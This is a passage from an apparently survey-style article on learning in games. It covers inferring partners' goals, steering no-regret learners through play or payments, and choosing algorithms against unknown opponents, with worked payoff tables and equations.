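| Estimation without hard limits | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2.01 m |
| Goals guessed from starting lane and speed | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8.18 m |
| Others assumed to keep a constant velocity | 28 | 44 | 43 | 3.07 m |

The method in the second row also re-estimated goals, but it ignored limits such as lane boundaries when doing so. Its costs were about as low as the full planner's, and neither method's costs were significantly higher than those of a planner that knew the true goals. Including the limits mainly made the robot safer in dense traffic.

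The planner took 0.08 seconds per step with three players, 0.29 with five and 0.68 with seven, so it was fast enough only with three. Using a neural network to supply a good first guess cut the time for seven players by more than 60%, but this was still too slow. In two hardware demonstrations, a small wheeled robot followed another robot and then a person without knowing where they were going. Planning took 0.035 seconds on average.

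The simulated drivers made the task easier than real traffic would. They played the equilibrium that the robot assumed, and they already knew everyone's goals, including the robot's. The robot also keeps only a single best guess about each driver, so if a driver is equally likely to want either of two lanes, the planner can't represent that uncertainty or hedge against it. Liu and colleagues suggest that future work estimate a full distribution instead.

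Their robot learns from whatever happens but doesn't choose its movements in order to learn. *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combines trajectory planning with the kind of probing in the three-room example. A leader has a list of objectives the follower might have, and chooses movements that make the follower's predicted paths differ as much as possible between those objectives. In simulations, this identified the follower's objective faster than random movements did.

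### When the players' goals only partly agree

Kleine Büning and colleagues' helper can treat its partner's reward as its own. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* instead lets the learner's and the expert's rewards differ in any way. Its method, BISIRL, alternates between estimating the expert's reward from how the expert responds and adjusting the learner's policy to increase the learner's own return.

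The researchers compared BISIRL with the cooperative method, which assumes a shared reward, and with agents trained on both true rewards. In a StarCraft task with a shared reward, all three earned about 19. In a simulated navigation task where a robot and a human had different goals, the robot's return was −20.2 when the agents knew both rewards, −21.1 with BISIRL and −54.2 with the cooperative method. The human's return also fell sharply under the cooperative method because it wrongly assumed a shared goal.

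The results of a third task, a game of deception, are harder to interpret. The cooperative method gave both sides higher returns than the agents with the true rewards got, although those agents were supposed to represent the best achievable performance. Part of the difficulty is that the researchers computed both players' policies from the inferred rewards before scoring them, so the returns measure how well the method reproduces the whole interaction, not how well the learner would do against the real expert.

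### Preparing for unknown collaborators

An agent can do most of its learning before it meets its partners. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, assume that the partners' reward is a mixture of known components, such as caution and aggression. Their method, STUN, trains stand-in partners for many different mixtures, together with AI agents whose policies take the mixture as an input. When the AI agents meet real partners, they estimate the mixture by comparing the partners' actions with examples from the stand-ins, then switch to the matching policy without further training.

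STUN uses the probability-weighted average of the mixtures it considers possible, rather than the most probable one. Expected return is proportional to the reward, so an agent that expects to learn nothing more does best by maximising the average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proved this for a robot whose human has finished demonstrating. The proof that STUN's policies become optimal also assumes that the estimates are unbiased, which the STUN researchers justify only for unlimited data.

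On one StarCraft map, STUN played with 11 kinds of simulated partner. It scored 2.31 on average, against 2.07 for agents that were always aggressive and 1.80 for the best agents trained on many rewards without inferring the current one. STUN had the highest score with nine of the 11 partners. The partners either had goals that mixed the two components STUN had trained on or came from standard training algorithms, so the test doesn't show how STUN performs with partners whose goals fall outside the family it assumes.

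The researchers also tested STUN with partners whose goals changed every 20 epochs in a predator-and-prey task. STUN needed 5 to 10 epochs to catch up after each change, so it spent a quarter to a half of the time adapting. If the goals had changed every five epochs, it might never have caught up. The goals changed on a fixed schedule, whereas a learning partner would also change in response to STUN's actions.

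## Finding out a learning agent's payoffs by playing against it or paying it

An agent with goals of its own may do better by hiding them, whereas a partner who shares a player's goals has a reason to reveal them. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a player that repeatedly faces a no-regret learner without knowing the learner's payoffs. The player wants its Stackelberg value, the best average payoff it can get by committing to one strategy.

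If our player knew the agent's payoffs, it could work out the best strategy to commit to, repeat it, and wait for the agent to learn the best response. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) showed that, under mild conditions on the game, our player can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value this way. If our player doesn't know the agent's payoffs, it has to learn them from how the agent plays.

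### Two games that look the same

Zhang and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general. There are two games that give our player the same payoffs, and for any algorithm our player might use, there is a no-regret learning agent against which our player falls short of its Stackelberg value in at least one of the games. The shortfall is a constant amount per round, however long they play. This is true even if our player knows it is in one of these two games.

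The games contain a small positive number, set to 0.1 here:

| Our player's action | Agent's action | Our player's payoff | Agent's payoff in game 1 | Agent's payoff in game 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1, action 2 is better for the agent whatever our player does, so our player's best choice is also action 2, which earns it 0.1 per round. In game 2, the agent does best by matching our player's action. If our player commits to playing action 1 slightly more than half the time, the agent's best response is action 1, and our player earns almost 0.5 per round.

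The agent can hide which game it is in by always choosing action 2. To do well in game 1, our player must then choose action 2 in nearly every round. Our player sees the same behaviour in game 2, so it also chooses action 2 there and earns about 0.1 instead of 0.5. The agent has no regret in either game, because action 2 is the best response to what our player is doing. The agent also gains from hiding in game 2, where it earns about 1 per round instead of the roughly 0.5 it would get if our player steered it.

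An agent that always chose action 2 would not be a no-regret learner, because in game 2 it would do badly against someone who always chose action 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the agent add up the payoff it has lost through our player's departures from action 2, and switch to a standard no-regret algorithm if the total gets too high. Suppose our player expects to choose action 1 in 1,000 of a million rounds. The agent could tolerate about 31,600 such rounds before switching. The probability of our player reaching that number would be at most about 3%, and the agent's regret would still be only about 0.03 per round.

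### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out getting the full Stackelberg value in both games, but our player could still do tolerably well in both. By choosing action 1 in 51% of rounds from the start, it would earn 0.49 in game 2 and 0.049 in game 1. Whether it should accept the loss in game 1 depends on how likely each game is. (The next section covers players who choose an algorithm by weighing up possible opponents in this way.)

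The proof also gives the agent an unusual advantage by setting its tolerance for regret above whatever our player loses by exploring. If our player knew a limit on the agent's regret, it could explore for longer than the agent could disguise which game it is playing. Suppose the agent's total regret can never exceed 1,000 in a million rounds, and our player starts with 25,000 rounds of action 1. In game 2, each action 2 adds 1 to the agent's regret, so the agent can choose it at most 1,000 times. In game 1, each action 1 adds 0.1, so the agent can choose it at most 10,000 times. Our player can therefore tell the games apart, and the test lowers its average payoff over the million rounds by only about 0.01.

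Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, do assume such a limit, defining a no-regret learner as one whose total regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^c$, for some $c$ below 1. They prove that our player can then learn its Stackelberg strategy in any game where it could do so by asking the agent for its best responses. But if it would need $Q$ questions, learning from play may take a number of rounds exponential in $Q$. For some games this is unavoidable against a common family of algorithms that favour whichever action would have earned the most so far. The number of rounds is only polynomial in $Q$ against agents whose regret is small over every stretch of the game, not just over the whole game.

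### Regions of best response

Zhang and colleagues next ask what our player needs to know about the agent. It doesn't need the agent's exact payoffs, only which of its own mixed strategies lead to which response. Let $x$ be our player's mix of actions, and let $A_i$ and $B_i$ list our player's and the agent's payoffs when the agent chooses action $i$. The region of best response for action $i$ is

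$$E_i=\{x:\; x^\top B_i\ge x^\top B_j\ \text{ for every other action } j\}.$$

In game 2, the region for the agent's action 1 contains every mix in which our player chooses action 1 at least half the time. The other mixes belong to the region for action 2, along with the even mix, which is in both. The Stackelberg value is the best payoff that our player can get in any region:

$$V=\max_i\,\max_{x\in E_i}\,x^\top A_i.$$

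Our player can find it by solving one linear program per region. The usual ambiguity about an agent's rewards doesn't matter here, because the regions stay the same if we rescale the rewards or add a bonus that depends only on our player's action.

The best point usually lies on the border of a region, which causes a problem. In game 2 it is the even mix, where the agent is indifferent and could choose action 2 for ever without regret. Our player should therefore stay a distance $d$ inside the region, by choosing action 1 with probability $0.5+d$. This safety margin costs it $d$ per round. But each wrong response now costs the agent $2d$, so an agent whose total regret is at most $f(T)$ can make at most $f(T)/2d$ of them. Our player's total loss is of order

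$$dT+\frac{f(T)}{d},$$

which is smallest when $d$ is about $\sqrt{f(T)/T}$. With a million rounds and a regret limit of 1,000, the best margin in game 2 is about 0.015, and our player earns at least 0.47 per round instead of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues prove that a player who repeats one strategy can't improve on this rate in general, even if it knows the agent's payoffs.

The margin also allows for errors in our player's knowledge of the regions. This suggests exploring first and then committing. Our player uses a small share of the rounds to learn the regions, then repeats the best strategy that is safely inside one of them. The plan requires each of the agent's actions to be either strictly best against some mix or never best. Both games above meet this condition, so exploring is the only difficulty in them.

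### Two kinds of agent whose payoffs our player can recover

Exploration works if our player knows something about how the agent learns. In the first case that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the agent has two actions and always shifts towards the better response to our player's last move. Our player can see the agent's probabilities, not just its actions. It plays a mix and checks whether the agent's probability of choosing action 1 goes up in the next round. (As printed, the test misreads an agent that already chooses action 1 with certainty, because its probability can't rise any further.)

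A binary search then finds the border between the two regions. Each test takes two rounds and halves the interval that contains the border. For a margin of 0.015, our player needs two tests at the ends and seven in between, or 18 rounds. If our player has $m$ actions, it can run a search for each of the $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a similar approach works when the agent has more than two actions.

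In the second case, the agent uses mirror ascent, a family of algorithms that includes the widely used multiplicative weights method, and our player knows the exact update rule and step sizes. Our player can therefore work backwards from each change in the agent's strategy to the payoffs that caused it, as the observers of a single learner did in an earlier section. For example, if the agent uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1 and our player plays action 1 for one round, the agent's log-odds of choosing action 1 rise by 0.1 in game 2 and fall by 0.01 in game 1.

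The updates may be noisy, perhaps because the agent adds noise to hide its payoffs. Our player therefore repeats each of its own actions many times and averages the results. If the agent's regret is of order $\sqrt T$, our player can keep its loss from exploring to order $T^{2/3}$, less than the $T^{3/4}$ it loses to the safety margin anyway. These results are theoretical and depend on our player knowing the agent's update rule. An agent could use a different rule to hide its payoffs.

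### Why searching for the tipping point fails

In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, our player watches the learning agent and adds a payment to whatever it earns, instead of acting in the game. Our player sets an amount for each action and can change these amounts from round to round, but the agent chooses its action before it knows the current amounts.

Suppose the agent has two actions, A and B, and A is worth 0.6 more to it. If the agent responded only to the current payment, we could measure this gap by paying for B and finding the amount at which the agent switches. But a no-regret learner's choice usually depends on earlier payments too, so it may switch at a different amount.

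For example, our player might spend 1,000 rounds paying the agent 1 each time it chooses B. B is then better by 0.4 per round and builds up a total lead of 400. If our player now lowers the payment to 0.5, A becomes better by 0.1 per round. An agent that always chooses the action with the higher total will stick with B for another 4,000 rounds, until the lead is gone. Our player could easily conclude that the gap is less than 0.5. The agent's behavior is still consistent with no-regret learning, because B was at least as good as A over the whole period.

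Negative regret makes this worse. If an agent has earned 50 more than any single action would have, as the player in the 100-round matching game did, it can lose 50 before its regret becomes positive. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* concludes that we can say nothing about how such an agent will behave until it has lost that surplus.

### Payments that cancel the agent's utilities

The solution is to treat the payments as moves in a zero-sum game. The agent tries to maximise its utility plus the payment, and our player tries to minimise that total. Our player has to choose payments between 0 and 2 that average 1 across the actions, so it can't pay nothing for every action. Its best strategy is to make all actions equally attractive by paying more for the actions the agent likes less.

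In the example, measured from their average, A is worth 0.3 and B is worth −0.3. Payments of 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B make both worth 1, and the difference between the payments is the gap of 0.6. Our player doesn't know this in advance, but it can get there by always lowering the payment for what the agent has just chosen:

$$p^{t+1}=\Pi\big[p^t-\eta\,x^t\big].$$

Here $p^t$ lists the payments in round $t$, $x^t$ lists the agent's probabilities, and $\eta$ is the step size. $\Pi$ adjusts the result so that the payments stay within their limits and average 1. The formula doesn't contain the agent's utilities, so our player can use it without knowing them.

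With a step size of 0.02, each choice of A moves 0.01 from A's payment to B's, and each choice of B moves it back. The table follows an agent that always chooses the action with the higher total so far, starting with A:

| Round (approximate) | Payment for A | Payment for B | Extra payment for B | A's total lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 9 |
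| 60 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | −9 |
| 120 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent reacts late because it remembers past payoffs. At round 30 the payments cancel its preference for A, but it keeps choosing A until round 60 because A's total payoff is still higher. The extra payment for B therefore rises above 0.6, then falls just as far below it, and never settles. Its average still approaches 0.6. The error in this average equals A's lead in total payoff divided by the number of rounds, so after 5,000 rounds it is at most about 0.002.

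The argument works for any no-regret algorithm. If the estimate stayed wrong, one action's lead in total payoff over the others would have to keep growing. The agent would have to choose that action to avoid regret, and each time it did, our player would lower the payment for it, so the lead could not keep growing.

### How many rounds it takes and what it costs

If the agent has $m$ actions and its regret over $T$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt T$, our player can learn its utilities to within $\epsilon$, up to a constant, in a number of rounds of order

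$$\frac{m^3+C^2m^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds. No method can improve on this scaling, because an agent could act as though its utilities were slightly different and still stay within its permitted regret. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes at least $C^2/4\epsilon^2$ rounds, which is 2,500 for $C=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$.

The information is expensive. In the example, our player pays an average of 1 per round to measure a gap of 0.6. The paper also proves that the total payment needed to learn a game grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so a better payment scheme would not help much.

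With several learning agents, our player measures one agent's utilities at a time, for each combination of the others' actions. It signals an action to each of the other agents and pays them 2 for complying, which outweighs any difference in their utilities. The agent being measured gets a special signal. The method assumes that each agent has low regret for each signal separately, so an agent can't build up a surplus while others are being measured and use it to offset regret later. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

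### Steering with payments

Once our player knows the utilities, it can decide which behaviour is worth paying for. If it gains 1 when the agent switches from A to B, it can pay slightly more than 0.6 and keep nearly 0.4. If it gains only 0.5, it should not pay for the switch.

With several agents, our player can also send private recommendations and make payments depend on them. In the paper's example, two agents each choose X or Y. The first wants their actions to differ, and the second wants them to match. Our player must prevent both from choosing X, however much it has to pay. It can recommend each of the other three combinations a third of the time, and pay the second agent 1 for choosing X when the first has been told to choose Y. Neither agent can then gain by disobeying, and our player pays an average of 1/3 per round. It would have to pay more if the payments didn't depend on the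 recommendations.

In general, our player first learns the utilities, then computes the best scheme of this kind and adds a small bonus for obedience to cover errors in its estimates. After $T$ rounds, its average result, net of payments, falls short of the best scheme's by order $T^{-1/4}$, so halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. Against some no-regret agents, the player could not do better than the best scheme in the long run even if it had known their utilities from the start.

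Sometimes the payments have to continue indefinitely. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) gives a game in which signals can't steer the players to the desired outcome, even when combined with payments whose average shrinks to zero.

### Why the two papers don't contradict each other

In the impossibility proof, the agent can hide which game it is in by always choosing action 2, which is a good response in both games to what our player wants to do. With payments, the agent can't do this without regret. Suppose the other side of the game is held at action 1 while our player adjusts the payments. If the agent keeps choosing action 2, the payment for action 1 rises to 2 and the payment for action 2 falls to 0. The agent then gives up 1.9 per round in game 1 and 3 per round in game 2. To avoid regret, it has to respond to the payments, and our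 player can then tell from the average payments which game the agent is in.

Payments also let our player measure the scale of the agent's payoffs. By choosing its own actions, our player can at most learn the agent's best response to each mix of them, which leaves that scale unknown and reveals almost nothing about an action that is never best. A payment is in known units, so it shows how much worse one action is than another. Signals help by separating the current test from earlier ones.

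The two papers also make different assumptions about regret. The agent in the impossibility proof adapts its tolerance for regret to our player's exploring, whereas the steering result with payments assumes a limit on regret of order $\sqrt T$. Our player needs some such limit to know when it can stop measuring and start steering. If it had known a limit, it could also have told games 1 and 2 apart by play alone, as the test with 25,000 rounds showed. So payments are not the only reason for the more positive result.

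### Games with hidden information

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extended the approach to games with several stages and hidden information, such as poker. Our player knows the rules but sees only how each game went, not what the agents would have done in situations that didn't arise.

Their method again searches for the tipping point. To solve the memory problem, it gives the agents a new context, a label for the situation they are in, at every step of the search. The researchers assume that an agent learns separately in each context, so earlier payments no longer affect it.

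When the gap is 0.6, our player starts out knowing only that it is between 0 and 1, and tests payments of 0.25 and 0.75 for B. If the agent's regret constant $C$ is 1, each test takes 256 rounds. The agent mostly refuses the lower payment and mostly accepts the higher one. After allowing for the agent's mistakes, our player can narrow the range to between 0.17 and 0.83. The next payments are 0.33 and 0.67. The agent may split its choices at 0.67, which is close to the gap, but it will clearly refuse 0.33. At least one of the two payments always gets a clear answer, so each step shrinks the range by at least a sixth.

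For a single agent, the number of rounds is of order $mC^2/\epsilon^2$, which grows more slowly with the number of actions than the earlier bound. Games with several stages are much harder. Our player has to learn how much each action is worth at each decision point for every combination of complete plans the agents might follow, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the game. The bound also increases when a decision point is rarely reached. If one comes up in 1% of games, the bound is 10,000 times larger than if it always came up.

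Yorulmaz and Başar also combine learning and steering in one algorithm. It steers the agents toward the best outcome that our player could sustain by recommendations alone, so the payments can eventually shrink toward zero. The shortfall from this outcome shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, but average payments shrink only in proportion to $T^{-1/8}$. Halving the average payment therefore takes about 256 times as many rounds. Our player also promises a large payment to any agent that obeys when another doesn't. With two agents and a million rounds, this payment is about 90, although no agent's utility in the game itself is more than 1.

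Yorulmaz and Başar tested the algorithm on simulated agents in a stag hunt and in Kuhn poker, a simplified two-player poker game. In the stag hunt, the agents began to follow recommendations after the first few updates, and our player then gradually improved its recommendations. This was an easy case because hunting stag together was already an equilibrium and was the best outcome for our player. In Kuhn poker, payments, disobedience and our player's shortfall all decreased after an initial period. The reported results cover only the steering rounds, so they exclude what our player paid to learn the agents' utilities. All the simulated agents learned separately in each context, an assumption that Yorulmaz and Başar say is important to relax in future work. The memory problem could return if an agent carried lessons between contexts.

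## Choosing a learning algorithm before meeting an unknown opponent

In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) work out which learning algorithm a player should use when it knows its own payoffs but not its opponent's. Our player has a list of possible opponents, called types, each with its own payoffs and a probability. Before the game, our player commits to an algorithm, a rule that determines its play in every round from what the opponent has done so far. The opponent knows this algorithm and chooses the sequence of actions that maximizes its own total payoff. Our player is now the learner being exploited, whereas in the previous section it exploited a learning agent.

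### Why having no regret isn't enough

A no-regret algorithm may seem a safe choice, but an opponent who knows the algorithm can sometimes take advantage of it. Here is a game in which this happens:

| Our player's action | Opponent's action | Our player's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
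| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose our player always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far, and the opponent plays action 1 for 50 rounds and then action 2 for 50. Our player earns 25 from action 1 in the first half. It keeps playing action 1 for another 25 rounds, until it has lost these earnings, and then plays action 3 for the last 25. It ends up with 0 and the opponent with 50. Our player has no regret, because no single action would have earned it more than 0. But if the opponent had repeated action 1 throughout, our player would have earned 0.5 per round.

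The opponent couldn't have done this with a fixed strategy. It gains only when our player chooses action 3, which is a best response only if the opponent plays action 1 at least half the time. Playing action 1 that often loses the opponent at least as much as it gains, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

Common no-regret algorithms such as multiplicative weights can be exploited in this way because they are mean-based, that is, they hardly ever choose an action whose total payoff so far is clearly lower than another action's. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite an auction in which the seller can leave a bidder using such an algorithm with no profit.

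A stronger guarantee, called no swap regret, prevents this. In the last 25 rounds our player always chose action 3, when action 2 would have earned it 25 more in total. An algorithm has no swap regret if, in the long run, replacing one action with another in this way would not have raised its average payoff. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* proves that an opponent can't average more than its Stackelberg value against such an algorithm. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove the converse, that for any algorithm without the guarantee, there is a game in which some opponent can beat its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round.

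### From algorithms to menus

There are far too many algorithms to compare one by one. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, got round this by looking only at what an opponent can achieve against each of them. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the two players' mixes of actions in round $t$, the average joint outcome is

$$\phi=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t\otimes y_t,$$

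where $x_t\otimes y_t$ lists the probability of every pair of actions. Both players' average payoffs depend only on $\phi$, so the order of play doesn't matter once $\phi$ is fixed. The menu of an algorithm is the set of all average outcomes that an opponent can bring about against it in a long game. The opponent in effect picks its favourite outcome from the menu.

For example, if our player always chooses action 2, the opponent can only choose its own mix of actions, so the menu contains every outcome in which our player always plays action 2. If our player alternates between actions 1 and 2, the opponent can play one way in odd rounds and another way in even rounds, so the menu contains every outcome in which our player uses each action half the time.

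A menu is always convex, because an opponent can aim for one outcome in part of the game and for another in the rest. A menu must also contain an outcome of the form $x\otimes y$ for every possible mix $y$ of the opponent's actions, because if the opponent repeats $y$ throughout, the average outcome has to combine $y$ with some mix $x$ of our player's actions. The 2024 paper uses a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956 to prove that any closed convex set meeting this second condition is a menu. When the condition holds, our player can keep the average outcome close to the set whatever the opponent does.

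Adding outcomes to a menu, along with the mixtures they make possible, therefore always produces another menu. Our player can offer the opponent a fixed schedule of moves that leads to the new outcome, and return to its original algorithm if the opponent departs from the schedule. This means our player can search for a convex set instead of searching for an algorithm directly. Each type of opponent will pick only one outcome from the set, so our player only needs to find one outcome per type and a fallback in case the opponent doesn't cooperate.

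### Two shops and two types of competitor

Suppose our player runs a shop and sets a high or a low price each day. Its competitor is equally likely to be a discounter or a luxury shop:

| Our price | Competitor's price | Our payoff | Discounter's payoff | Luxury shop's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| High | Low | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Low | High | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Low | Low | 1 | 1 | 0 |

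Our player always earns 1 more by charging the low price than the high price, so a no-regret algorithm ends up charging the low price almost every day. The discounter then does best with a low price and the luxury shop with a high one. Our player earns 1 against the discounter and 3 against the luxury shop, or 2 on average. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* shows that, for a player with only two actions, having no regret is the same as having no swap regret. All no-regret algorithms therefore have the same menu in this game, and our player can do better only by accepting some regret.

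One option is to add an outcome in which the competitor always charges the high price and our player matches it every other day. The discounter gets 1 per day from this, as much as when both prices are low. But the luxury shop prefers this outcome too, because it gets 1.5 instead of 1, so our player earns 2.5 per day against either type.

Our player can do slightly better with a deal that only the discounter wants. In every five days, both shops charge the high price on one day, only the competitor does on three days, and only our player does on one day. The discounter still averages 1, and our player averages 2.2. The luxury shop would also average 1, which is no more than it gets by charging the high price while our player's price is low. Our player therefore earns 2.2 against the discounter and 3 against the luxury shop. The average of 2.6 is the best that any algorithm can achieve here,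 compared with 2.75 if our player knew the competitor's type. (Both types are indifferent between their options, and the theory assumes they then do what suits our player. A few more days on which only our player charges the high price, and a few less on which only the competitor does, would give each type a clear preference.)

To implement this menu, our player charges the low price on the first day. If the competitor does the same, our player starts the five-day cycle; otherwise, it keeps its price low. If the competitor departs from the cycle, our player charges the low price forever. The discounter could make a small one-off gain by departing, but could average at most 1 after that.

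### The best no-regret algorithm

Our player may want a no-regret guarantee anyway, as protection against opponents who aren't on its list. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that it can then find the best algorithm by solving a linear program. Let $\alpha_i$ be the probability of type $i$, $\phi_i$ the outcome intended for it, $U$ our player's payoff and $U_i$ the payoff of type $i$. The program is

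$$\max_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k}\ \sum_{i}\alpha_i\,U(\phi_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_i(\phi_i)\ge U_i(\phi_j),\quad U_i(\phi_i)\ge v_i,$$

where our player must also have no regret in any of the outcomes. The left-hand constraint ensures that no type prefers an outcome meant for another. In the other constraint, $v_i$ is the Stackelberg value of type $i$, which it can get against any no-regret algorithm. If the opponent departs from its schedule, our player falls back on an algorithm with no swap regret, which gives the opponent no more than $v_i$.

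The time needed is polynomial in the number of actions and types. This is surprising because finding the best single mix of actions to commit to against an opponent of unknown type is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists for it unless P = NP.

Our player needs at least three actions before there is any choice between no-regret menus. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an example with one type of opponent, shown here with a small constant set to 0.1:

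| Our player's action | Opponent's action | Our player's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If our player has no swap regret, it almost never uses action 3, because action 2 is always better. The opponent then does best by repeating action 2. Our player responds with action 1 and earns 3, while the opponent earns 1. Both do better if our player plays action 3 against the opponent's action 1 in half the rounds, and action 1 against the opponent's action 2 in the other half. Our player then averages 5 and the opponent 2. Our player has no regret, since the best single action would have averaged 4.6. It does have swap regret, because action 2 would have earned 0.1 more whenever it chose action 3. With no swap regret, our player would avoid this average loss of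 0.05 per round but would earn 3 per round instead of 5.

No-swap-regret algorithms are still a reasonable default, because the 2024 paper proves that no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible opponent and better against some. Multiplicative weights lacks this property in some games, where our player could switch to another algorithm and do better against some opponents without doing worse against any.

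### Without the no-regret requirement

In the shop game, our player had to accept regret of 0.4 per day against the discounter to get the best result. Algorithms that allow regret are generally harder to find because they have no ready-made fallback. For each set of outcomes it considers, our player must check that it can stop every type from getting more than its intended outcome gives. Charging the low price does this in the shop game, but in larger games a suitable fallback may be hard to find or not exist.

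If our player has $m$ actions, the opponent has $n$, and there are $k$ types, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can find an algorithm within $\epsilon$ of the best in time

$$\Big(\frac{mnk}{\epsilon}\Big)^{O(\min(mn,\,k))}.$$

The running time is polynomial in the size of the game if the number of types is fixed, and polynomial in the number of types if the size of the game is fixed, but it grows exponentially if both grow. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that checking for a fallback is NP-hard in general. This doesn't prove that finding the best algorithm is equally hard, but a fast method would have to avoid the check.

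They found a way to avoid it when our player wants to maximise its payoff against the worst type on the list instead of its average payoff. Our player starts with the most optimistic target and assigns each type its favourite outcome among those that meet the target. It then tries to stop every type from getting more than its assigned outcome would give it. If our player has no suitable move in some round, the target was impossible, so it lowers the target by $\epsilon$ and starts again. Each round takes polynomial time, and our player's long-run payoff is within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case payoff.

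In the shop game the initial target would be 3, which our player reaches only if it always charges the low price and the competitor always charges the high one. The discounter gets 0 from this outcome, and by charging the low price itself it can show that our player can't hold it to 0. The target then falls until it reaches 2.5, where the discounter's favourite outcome gives it 1. Our player therefore offers the first deal, in which it matches the high price every other day. This deal is better than the five-day cycle in the worst case (2.5 against 2.2) but worse on average (2.5 against 2.6).

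Our player does not need to work out in advance which targets are possible, because the opponent has to demonstrate that a target is too high. If the opponent fails to do so, our player gets more than the guarantee. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues leave open whether a similar method could work for the average payoff.

### What the results assume

The prior is probably the hardest input to obtain in practice. Our player might base it on earlier opponents, using the inference methods of previous sections, but these methods often leave many payoffs possible. Assigning a type the wrong probability only makes the chosen menu less profitable on average. Leaving out a type can do more damage because, without the no-regret requirement, our player chooses its fallback only to limit the payoffs of the types on its list.

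The opponent's knowledge of our player's algorithm partly helps our player, because a discounter who doesn't know about the five-day cycle won't ask for it. The assumption that the opponent has this knowledge fits a company that has to publish its algorithm better than it fits two strangers. Assuming that the opponent finds its best response is also demanding. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* that finding even an approximate best response can be NP-hard when the other player simply chooses whatever would have earned the most so far.

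Our player also benefits from choosing its algorithm first. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who choose their algorithms at the same time, when one knows the game and the other has only partial information. In some cases, the less informed player can't get its Stackelberg value on average in any equilibrium where neither player randomises over algorithms. Either the informed player's actions reveal too little about the game, or the informed player would switch to an algorithm that reveals less if the other player used the information.

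The model also lets each player see the other's exact probabilities after every round, whereas real players usually see only actions. The difference matters little while the players follow a schedule of definite moves, like the five-day cycle, because any departure is visible. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) defines menus for players who respond only to the opponent's past actions, although the opponent still sees those players' current probabilities.

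Collina and colleagues mainly study a group of players facing one opponent, such as sellers on a marketplace whose owner might manipulate their pricing algorithms. Even if each seller uses an algorithm with no swap regret, the owner may still gain by changing its strategy over time, because sellers who don't share a source of randomness can't coordinate their choices within a round. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the group, but the sellers have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithms can provide both this protection and no regret in all games unless there is a fast way to compute Nash equilibria, which most researchers doubt.

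### When the opponent's learning rule is unknown

Ahmadi and colleagues study the reverse situation, in which our player exploits an opponent that follows a fixed learning rule. Our player doesn't know the rule but has a list $F$ of candidates. Under each candidate, the opponent's mix of actions depends only on how often our player used each of its actions in the last $m$ rounds. Fictitious play with a limited memory is one such rule.

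Ahmadi and colleagues use "deception" to mean profiting by changing behaviour over time instead of repeating one fixed mix of actions. In one of their games, our player earns 1 if the two actions differ and loses 1 if they match, while the opponent wants them to match. The opponent also has a safe third action that gives it a tiny payoff and our player nothing. No fixed mix earns our player more than 0 against an opponent who best-responds to it. But if the opponent best-responds to the record of all past rounds, our player can earn about 0.5 per round by alternating between its two actions. After an even number of rounds, the record is balanced, so the opponent plays safe and our player earns 0. After an odd number, the opponent tries to match the action our player has used more often, but our player uses the other one and earns 1.

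Against an unknown rule, our player does the following:

1. For each rule on the list, find the sequence of $2m$ moves that earns the most in its last $m$ rounds if the opponent follows that rule. The first $m$ moves fill the opponent's memory, and the others take advantage of the result.
2. Treat each sequence as one option in a bandit problem, where the reward is what our player earns in the last $m$ rounds.
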